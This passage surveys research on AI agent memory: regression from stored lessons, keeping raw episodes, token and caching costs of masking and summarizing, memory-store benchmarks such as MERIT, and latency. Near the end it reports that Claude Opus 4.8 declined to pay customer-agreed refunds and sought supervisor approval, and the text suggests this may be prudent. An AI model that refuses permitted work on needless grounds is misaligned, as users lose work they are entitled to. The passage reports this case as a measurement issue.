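The agent without memory averaged 79.5%. Regression averaged 4.5% across the tests with WikiTrace and 6.5% with the same lessons but no sources. Access to the sources raised the cost of each task by 17%. The comparison with ExpeL is less fair because Lee and colleagues left out the example trajectories and repeated attempts it normally learns from.

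### Not every lost task is the memory's fault

When Lee and colleagues simply ran the agent again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. To see why, suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each run. It solves the task in at least two of three runs with probability

$$p^2(3 - 2p)$$

If an agent solves a task with probability p = 0.8 on each run, the task counts as "usually solved" about 90% of the time, but another run still fails 20% of the time. A memory with no effect would therefore show a Regression of 20% on such tasks.

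Compared with this baseline, WikiTrace made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve. With the three older methods, the agent failed about as many previously solved tasks as it did in a rerun, so those totals alone don't show that memory caused the failures.

Individual cases show that memory sometimes causes an agent to fail. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three runs without memory. The model traced 52% of the failures to a stored item and found no link to memory in the rest. Of the 184 failures it linked to memory, 70 involved wrong items and 86 involved correct items that the agent misread or applied too broadly. In the other 28, the agent followed a correct item but overlooked a better one. These figures are estimates, because the model could judge only from what the agents wrote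 and did.

Wrong lessons and lessons applied outside their scope caused 26 failures when the agent had no access to the sources and 13 when it did. The agent scored 10.4 points higher than one with the lessons alone when a failed action, an unexpected result or doubt about a lesson prompted it to open a linked source. When nothing had gone wrong, the advantage was 3.7 points.

Opening the sources doesn't explain all of the improvement. In runs where the agent never opened one, it still outperformed the agent with lessons alone by 0.6 to 12.4 points, depending on the test and the difficulty. It also reported using fewer lessons, so the prompt may have helped by making the agent more selective. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues automatically improved the prompt for an agent with damaged lessons. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3% when the new prompt included an instruction to treat stored strategies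 as tentative hints.

### Can an agent keep its raw episodes forever?

Zhang and colleagues concede that raw episodes alone are not enough, because the record keeps growing and an agent can't easily combine what it learned in different episodes without drawing general lessons. In their tests, 1,200 puzzles with solutions used about 733,000 tokens, so a one-million-token window would hold roughly 1,600. The same window would hold only 17 agent trajectories of the average length in AMA-Bench.

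Length alone did little harm in these tests. When the researchers added 3,200 irrelevant puzzles to the prompt, bringing it to about 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by only 2.2 points. But paying for that many tokens on every call would rarely make sense.

The limit applies to what the model reads, but the harness can store far more. A harness can also keep only the useful episodes. Xiong and colleagues capped EHRAgent's memory at its original size of 100 cases but let it replace the least useful ones, and the agent still did better than with a fixed memory. WikiTrace keeps full trajectories in files but puts every lesson into the prompt, so the prompt grows with the store. Lee and colleagues built each memory from at most 54 practice tasks and then froze it, so they did not test whether the method works after thousands of tasks.

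*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) follows an agent that keeps its whole record outside the prompt. It plays puzzle games that come without instructions and change from level to level. The harness logs every action and the resulting board, and the agent writes scripts to search the log. One log reached 24.9 megabytes while the prompt stayed the same size.

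The agent's notes were far from accurate. In one game, it first wrote that the player was two cells wide, then "corrected" this to one, and later restored the original description, leaving all three claims in the file. The agent could settle such contradictions by checking the log, and in that run, with Claude Opus 5, it cleared all 183 levels. The study didn't test the agent without notes, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

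The agent could not tell from the log that something true on one level would be false on the next. In another game, the controls reversed between levels, and in all three runs with Opus 5 the agent carried the old direction into the new level. In one run, it corrected the stored value, reused it on the following level, and was wrong again. In the other two, it changed its scripts to require a direction for each level, and from then on it found the right one within a few actions.

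## What each approach costs when every call is counted

A log on disk costs almost nothing until a model reads it. Memory becomes expensive through the reading and writing that models do, and published comparisons often count only part of that work. The full bill includes:

- reading the history at every call;
- writing and revising memories, which usually takes extra model calls;
- searching, for which Wu, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Addressing the Sustainable AI Trilemma*, list up to four model calls: deciding whether to search, rewriting the query, reranking the results and shortening them;
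- generating reflections, for which a model has to read the trajectory again;
- rereading those reflections and lessons at every later turn;
- the time the user spends waiting.

Tokens also have different prices. Yang and colleagues, who tested masking on newer open models, calculate the cost of a run as

$$\text{cost} = U + cC + pO$$

where U is the number of new input tokens, C the number of input tokens read from the cache, and O the number of output tokens. The weights c and p are the prices of a cached token and an output token relative to a new input token.

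Anthropic's *Pricing* gives p = 5 for its current models. Reading a cached token costs a tenth of the normal input price on most of them, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens, again a fortieth of the input price. Storing text in the cache costs 1.25 times the input price for five minutes, or twice the input price for an hour.

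### The example run with caching

The coding agent from the earlier example starts with 5,000 tokens, makes 50 calls and adds 2,000 tokens per turn, of which 1,680 are tool output. The totals below are in full-price tokens, and each cached token counts as a tenth of one. They exclude the model's output, cache storage fees and the placeholders.

1. **Keeping everything.** The agent reads 2.7 million tokens, but only 103,000 are new to the call that reads them. The other 2,597,000 come from the cache and cost 259,700, for a total of about 363,000.
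2. **Masking one old output every turn.** The first 11 calls cost 39,000. From call 12 on, the harness masks the output just before the latest ten turns. The cache match ends there, so the provider has to process those ten turns again at full price. That is 20,000 tokens in each of 39 calls, or 780,000. Cached text before that point adds about 44,000, for a total of about 863,000.
3. **Masking ten outputs at a time, at turns 21, 31 and 41.** The first 20 calls cost 86,700. Each masking makes the provider process 22,880 tokens again, and each of the nine calls that follow adds 2,000 new ones. The last 30 calls therefore include 122,640 full-price tokens, and their cached text adds about 109,000. The total is about 318,000.

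Masking every turn halves the number of tokens the agent reads but costs 2.4 times as much as keeping everything. The result also depends on the cache price:

| Method | No discount | Cached at 1/10 | Cached at 1/20 | Cached at 1/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 2,700,000 | 363,000 | 233,000 | 168,000 |
| Mask one output every turn | 1,390,000 | 863,000 | 834,000 | 820,000 |
| Mask ten at a time | 1,692,000 | 318,000 | 242,000 | 204,000 |
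| Fold away five subtasks | 750,000 | 162,000 | 130,000 | 113,000 |

Masking in batches saves 12% when cached tokens cost a tenth of the regular price, but keeping everything is cheaper at the lower prices of Anthropic's newest large models. Folding is cheapest in every case because it removes only the most recent text and leaves the rest of the cache intact. This assumes the folding agent also needs 50 calls, but Sun and colleagues' agent made about a third more calls per bug after training than before.

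Keeping everything on Opus 5.5 would cost about $1.35, made up of $0.52 for new text (including the storage fee), $0.52 for cached text and $0.32 for 16,000 output tokens. Without caching, the same run would cost about $11.

Long contexts can be expensive even when the cache price is low. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token for prompts over 100,000 tokens. The last two calls in the example exceed that limit, so keeping everything would cost as much as about 459,000 tokens at the lower rate, up from 363,000.

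### When removing text pays

Suppose the harness removes B tokens and the agent has R calls left, including the current one. Each call saves the cached price of those tokens, cB. But the S tokens after the removed text lose their discount once. Yang and colleagues therefore calculate that removal pays when

$$R\,c\,B > (1-c)\,S$$

In the example, masking a single output at turn 12 removes 1,680 tokens but forces the provider to reprocess 18,000 that were in the cache. With cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price, the agent would need 97 more calls to recover the cost, and masking on the next turn breaks the cache again. Masking ten outputs at once takes 12 calls to recover its cost. Only ten calls remain after the masking at turn 41, so it comes slightly too late.

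Rare, large removals do much better. With the default settings of Anthropic's context editing, the first clearing in the example would remove 75,600 tokens at turn 49, when the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. This clearing would pay for itself in three calls if cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, and in ten if they cost a fortieth. Anthropic advises developers to clear enough tokens each time to make breaking the cache worthwhile. *CliffCompaction* (2026) applies the same reasoning to summaries, leaving the context unchanged for a long time and then shrinking it drastically.

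The cache can also expire while the agent waits for the user or a slow tool. *TraceLab* (2026) collected 4,265 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, with 54.9 billion input tokens. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from these data that 95.7% of the input came from the cache, and that cached reads still made up 59.5% of spending. On average, 96% of a call's input came from the cache after a pause of less than a minute, 70% after 5 to 15 minutes, and 17% after more than an hour.

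If the example's cache expired just before the last call, that call would cost about 91,000 tokens more, a quarter of the cost of the whole run. But the harness could then remove old text from the context without losing any discount, so a long pause is a good time to do it.

### Agents react to missing text

The example assumes that the agent takes the same actions under every method. Yang and colleagues measured what happens when it can react, using 201 software bugs and three models. The table shows the change in cost compared with keeping everything:

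| Method | Qwen3.6-27B, cached at 1/10 | Same, no discount | Qwen3-Coder-30B, cached at 1/10 | Same, no discount | Qwen3.8-27B, cached at 1/10 | Same, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask every turn | +116% | −19% | +87% | −25% | +76% | −24% |
| Mask in batches of ten | +5% | −22% | +12% | −4% | −14% | −33% |
| Mask when the formula favors it | +3% | −26% | +2% | −21% | +7% | −21% |
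| Summarize | +22% | −14% | +28% | +3% | −19% | −53% |
| Review and trim past outputs | +36% | +4% | +31% | +7% | +29% | +2% |

With the first two models, no method was cheaper than keeping everything when cached text cost a tenth of the normal price. Summarization saved money with Qwen3.8-27B but lowered that model's solve rate by 7.8 points. The method in the last row uses a separate model call to review the trajectory and rewrite wasteful outputs. This method was expensive at both prices because it adds calls and every rewrite breaks the cache.

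To separate the cost of broken caches from the cost of changes in the agent's behavior, the researchers calculated what the unmasked runs would have cost if the harness had masked them. For Qwen3.6-27B, broken caches explained 90 of the 116 points of extra cost from masking every turn. In SWE-agent, masking in batches or by the formula would have saved 14% to 22% if the agent had behaved the same way. But the agent took 23 to 28 extra steps, and masking by the formula cost 9.6% more than no masking. In the worked example, six extra turns would erase the savings from masking in batches.

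Very long runs are an exception, because each removal saves money on more later calls. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 171 steps, and masking by the formula cut its cost by 13% even with cached text at a tenth of the price. Replacing old outputs with short digests produced by ordinary code cut the cost by 13% to 17%.

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, found a similar problem in bills for Claude Code. The most aggressive compression they tested removed 38.4% of tool-output tokens but raised the cost by 6.8%. Across tasks, the reduction in tool output correlated only weakly with the change in cost (0.15). Compression sometimes led the agent to search again or run more tests. In one case, the agent passed a shortened list of search results to a program that counted lines, so the count was wrong.

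Tool output accounted for only about 3% of the cost in the tests, while the system prompt and tool definitions accounted for 75%. Runs in the main test averaged about 4.5 turns, so there was little history to compress. There is more to compress in TraceLab's much longer Claude Code sessions, where the median call read 126,180 tokens from the cache.

### How published savings treat caching

The JetBrains study reported that masking more than halved the cost in four of five configurations, but those costs came from different sources. Lindenbauer and colleagues took the Gemini costs from Google's bill. For Qwen3-32B they used a price list with no cache discount, which they acknowledge inflates the costs. Leaving out the discount also favors masking, so developers who get one may save less by masking.

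The Gemini savings are harder to reconcile with the example because Google does offer a caching discount. One possible explanation is that its automatic caching doesn't guarantee the discount on every call. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested caching with agents that searched the web to answer research questions. Caching cut costs by 78% to 81% with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 28% to 41% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Gemini 2.5 Flash also got few discounts in the JetBrains study, there were fewer for masking to forfeit. The savings in *Don't Break the Cache* are somewhat optimistic because the tests filled the cache before measurement began, and every session used the same 10,000-token system prompt.

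Experiments can also share a cache by accident. When Yang and colleagues ran several versions of an agent side by side, one version could reuse text that another had just processed. This made one method look only 8% more expensive than the baseline, when the true difference was 36%.

Many other results in this field, including those for ReasoningBank and MGRetrieval, are plain token counts that weight new, cached and output tokens equally. A method that saves mostly cached tokens will save much less money than the count suggests, while one that shortens the agent's output will save more.

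### Lessons, reflections and retrieved code

Caching makes a stored lesson cheap to reread. With cached text at a tenth of the price, a 500-token lesson that stays at the start of the context for 50 calls costs the equivalent of 2,950 full-price tokens instead of 25,000. The lesson's position affects the cost more than its length does. If the harness inserts a new lesson at the start of the example's context at turn 30, the provider has to process 61,000 cached tokens again, which adds the equivalent of about 55,000 full-price tokens. Adding the lesson at the end costs 500 tokens, plus the equivalent of 50 for each later call.

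The same applies to generating a reflection. Caching makes the example run much cheaper, so one reflection can add much more to its cost than the 4% it adds without caching. If the harness sends the trajectory to a separate prompt, the model reads 103,000 tokens at full price, which adds 28% to the run's cost. If the harness asks for the reflection at the end of the existing conversation, most of that text comes from the cache and the reflection adds about 3%. To be worthwhile, the reflection has to raise the chance of success on the next attempt from 25% to 32% in the first case and to 26% in the second.

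Summaries have the same problem. Lindenbauer and colleagues note that each summary call processes a different set of turns under its own instructions, so it can reuse only the cached instructions.

Retrieved text can also cost more than the searching it replaces. Yang and colleagues gave coding agents a package of up to about 14,000 tokens of relevant code at the start of each task. The agents ran 18% to 34% fewer commands to read and search files, but they did not solve measurably more bugs, and their runs cost 33% to 42% more when cached text was billed at a tenth of the normal price. Agents without the package never opened 80% of the code in it, so most of the added text was unnecessary. Giving agents only the three most relevant functions, about 1,200 tokens, achieved a third to a half of the reduction in commands at roughly the same cost as no package.

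### Building a memory store

Building a memory store costs money up front, so it saves money only if enough questions follow. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared Mem0, including the cost of extracting facts, with a model that rereads the whole history for each question. They assumed that this model gets a 90% cache discount from the second question on. The memory system became cheaper after 13 questions with a history of 30,000 tokens, and after 9 with a history of 500,000.

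But cheaper answers may be less accurate. With a history of about 101,600 tokens, ten questions cost 5.68 cents with memory and 5.88 cents with the full history. If accuracy matched the LongMemEval scores of 49.0% with memory and 82.4% with the full history, each correct answer would cost about 1.2 cents with memory and 0.7 cents with the full history.

*Retrieval Beats Cheap Structured Memory* (2026) compared seven strategies on LoCoMo and LongMemEval: full context, only the latest text, a running summary, append-only notes, a table of current facts, keyword search, and the table and search combined. An inexpensive 8-billion-parameter model extracted the facts for the table.

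On 160 LoCoMo questions, keyword search cost 4.8% as much as full context. It answered 39.4% correctly, compared with 30.6% for full context, though the difference was not statistically significant. Each correct answer therefore cost about 27 times as much with full context. For LoCoMo questions that required several scattered facts, keyword search found only about 13% of the relevant turns.

The table of facts was the weakest memory method on both benchmarks. Even on questions about facts that had changed, where the researchers expected it to excel, it scored 37.5%, compared with 73.6% for keyword search. A 70-billion-parameter model extracted the facts much better and raised the table's score by 29.2 points, but the process then cost 1.8 times as much as full context. Each LongMemEval history has only one question, so that cost can't be spread over later ones.

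Full context scored highest on 254 other LongMemEval questions, which involved dates, several sessions or missing information. Keyword search scored 10.2 points lower, while search combined with the table did not differ significantly from full context. The cheapest method therefore depends on whether one passage is likely to contain the answer.

### MERIT: what memory adds per dollar

*When Does Memory Help?* introduces MERIT, a benchmark that tests whether agents can act on earlier conversations, not just answer questions about them. The agents use tools to do simulated work in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in one session, and the agent has to pay the right amount in a later one. An automatic check ensures that neither the new request nor the tools reveal the amount. On the hardest tasks, the customer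 changes the amount in between, and the agent must use the latest one.

The researchers compared six memory conditions in 23,440 sessions with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and counted the cost of every model call that wrote or searched memory. The success rates below are for tasks that depend on an updated fact, across the three models and three kinds of work. The costs are for simpler customer-support tasks with GPT-4.1 mini.

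| Memory | Success on updated facts (%) | Cost per session ($) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–5 | 0.00046 |
| Full replay | 100 | 0.00126 |
| Embedding retrieval | 30–95 | 0.00073 |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | 80–100 | 0.00095 |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 70–100 | 0.00066 |
| Fact store plus retrieval | 50–80 (GPT-4.1 mini only) | 0.00111 |

Embedding retrieval was less accurate and unreliable. With it, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 45%, 90% and 75% of the time in three runs of the same customer-support tests. Retrieval returned old and new values together, whereas a summary or fact store usually kept only the latest. Adding retrieval to the fact store reduced its accuracy by bringing back the old values.

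In the pilot study with GPT-4.1 mini, retrieval returned the correct value in 55 tasks with updated facts, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them (55%). The true share may be somewhat higher, because the automatic count missed some values that the agent had used. A person who checked 100 cases disagreed with the count in seven, each time for this reason.

These results seem to contradict the cost and retention study, in which search handled changed facts better than a table did. The difference probably comes from how well the model extracted the facts. MERIT's own fact store was also sensitive to extraction quality. When GPT-4.1 mini replaced hand-written extraction rules for IT operations, success on tasks requiring several facts fell from 100% to 40%.

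The researchers measured value for money by dividing each method's gain in successes over no memory by its extra cost. The fact store did best in customer support, with about 4,800 additional successes per extra dollar, and in personal assistance, with about 3,200. Retrieval did best in IT operations, with about 6,600. Full replay gave between 1,200 and 1,700, and the best method for each kind of work gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as many.

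This ratio is a poor guide when every option is cheap. Full replay costs about a twentieth of a cent more per session than retrieval. On tasks with updated facts, it raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. If the cost difference is similar on those tasks, full replay is the better choice whenever a completed task is worth more than a fifth of a cent. The ratio would matter more with long histories, but a session with full replay used only about 2,900 tokens here.

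An extra test with Claude Opus 4.8 shows how a success rate can mislead. On customer-support tasks with updated facts, Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75% of the time with full replay, while the three main models always succeeded. In the transcripts, it recalled and quoted the new refund amounts but declined to pay them, because the only evidence for them was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. It requested a supervisor's approval instead. That may be the right behavior for a real support agent, since a fraudster could seek a refund the same way.

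Without the full-replay condition, this caution would have looked like a memory failure, so the researchers recommend comparing each model with its own full-replay score. Claude Sonnet 5 did not have this problem, scoring 100% with full replay, a summary or the fact store, and 75% with retrieval. The Opus 4.8 test covered only one kind of work, with 50 sessions per condition.

### Delay

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, measured how long users wait for a reply and how much work it takes to build each memory store:

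| System | Search (s) | Answer (s) | Total wait (s) | Time to build (hours) | Tokens to build (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | – | 1.73 | 1.73 | – | – |
| LoCoMo's own retrieval method | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| SimpleMem | 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Nemori | 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| A-Mem | 0.06 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 15.0 | 1.5 |
| MAGMA | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.46 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
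| MemoryOS | 31.25 | 1.13 | 32.37 | 7.8 | 4.0 |

Most of the memory systems saved the user less than a second compared with full context. MemoryOS, which moves memories between several levels of storage, was far slower because of its search. Du and colleagues found on LongMemEval-S that the advantage of retrieval grows as histories get longer.

The time a system takes to build its memory store doesn't follow its token use. A-Mem used about a fifth as many tokens as Nemori but took more than four times as long. The user doesn't have to wait while a system writes memories in the background, but if the writing falls behind the conversation, the agent searches an outdated store.

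A cheaper model could write the memories, but it may make more mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found that 17.9% of Nemori's memory operations had formatting errors with GPT-4o-mini and 30.4% with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The software could recover from these errors, but the smaller model also gave much worse answers.

Caching reduces waiting time less than it reduces cost. With the best setting for each model, Lumer and colleagues found that it cut the time before the first word of a reply by 6% to 31%. Caching the whole conversation, rather than only the system prompt, made GPT-4o's replies start 8.8% later than with no caching. The model must still attend to cached text for every token it writes (*The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, 2026), so a long context can slow the rest of the reply even when the provider charges very little for the cached text.
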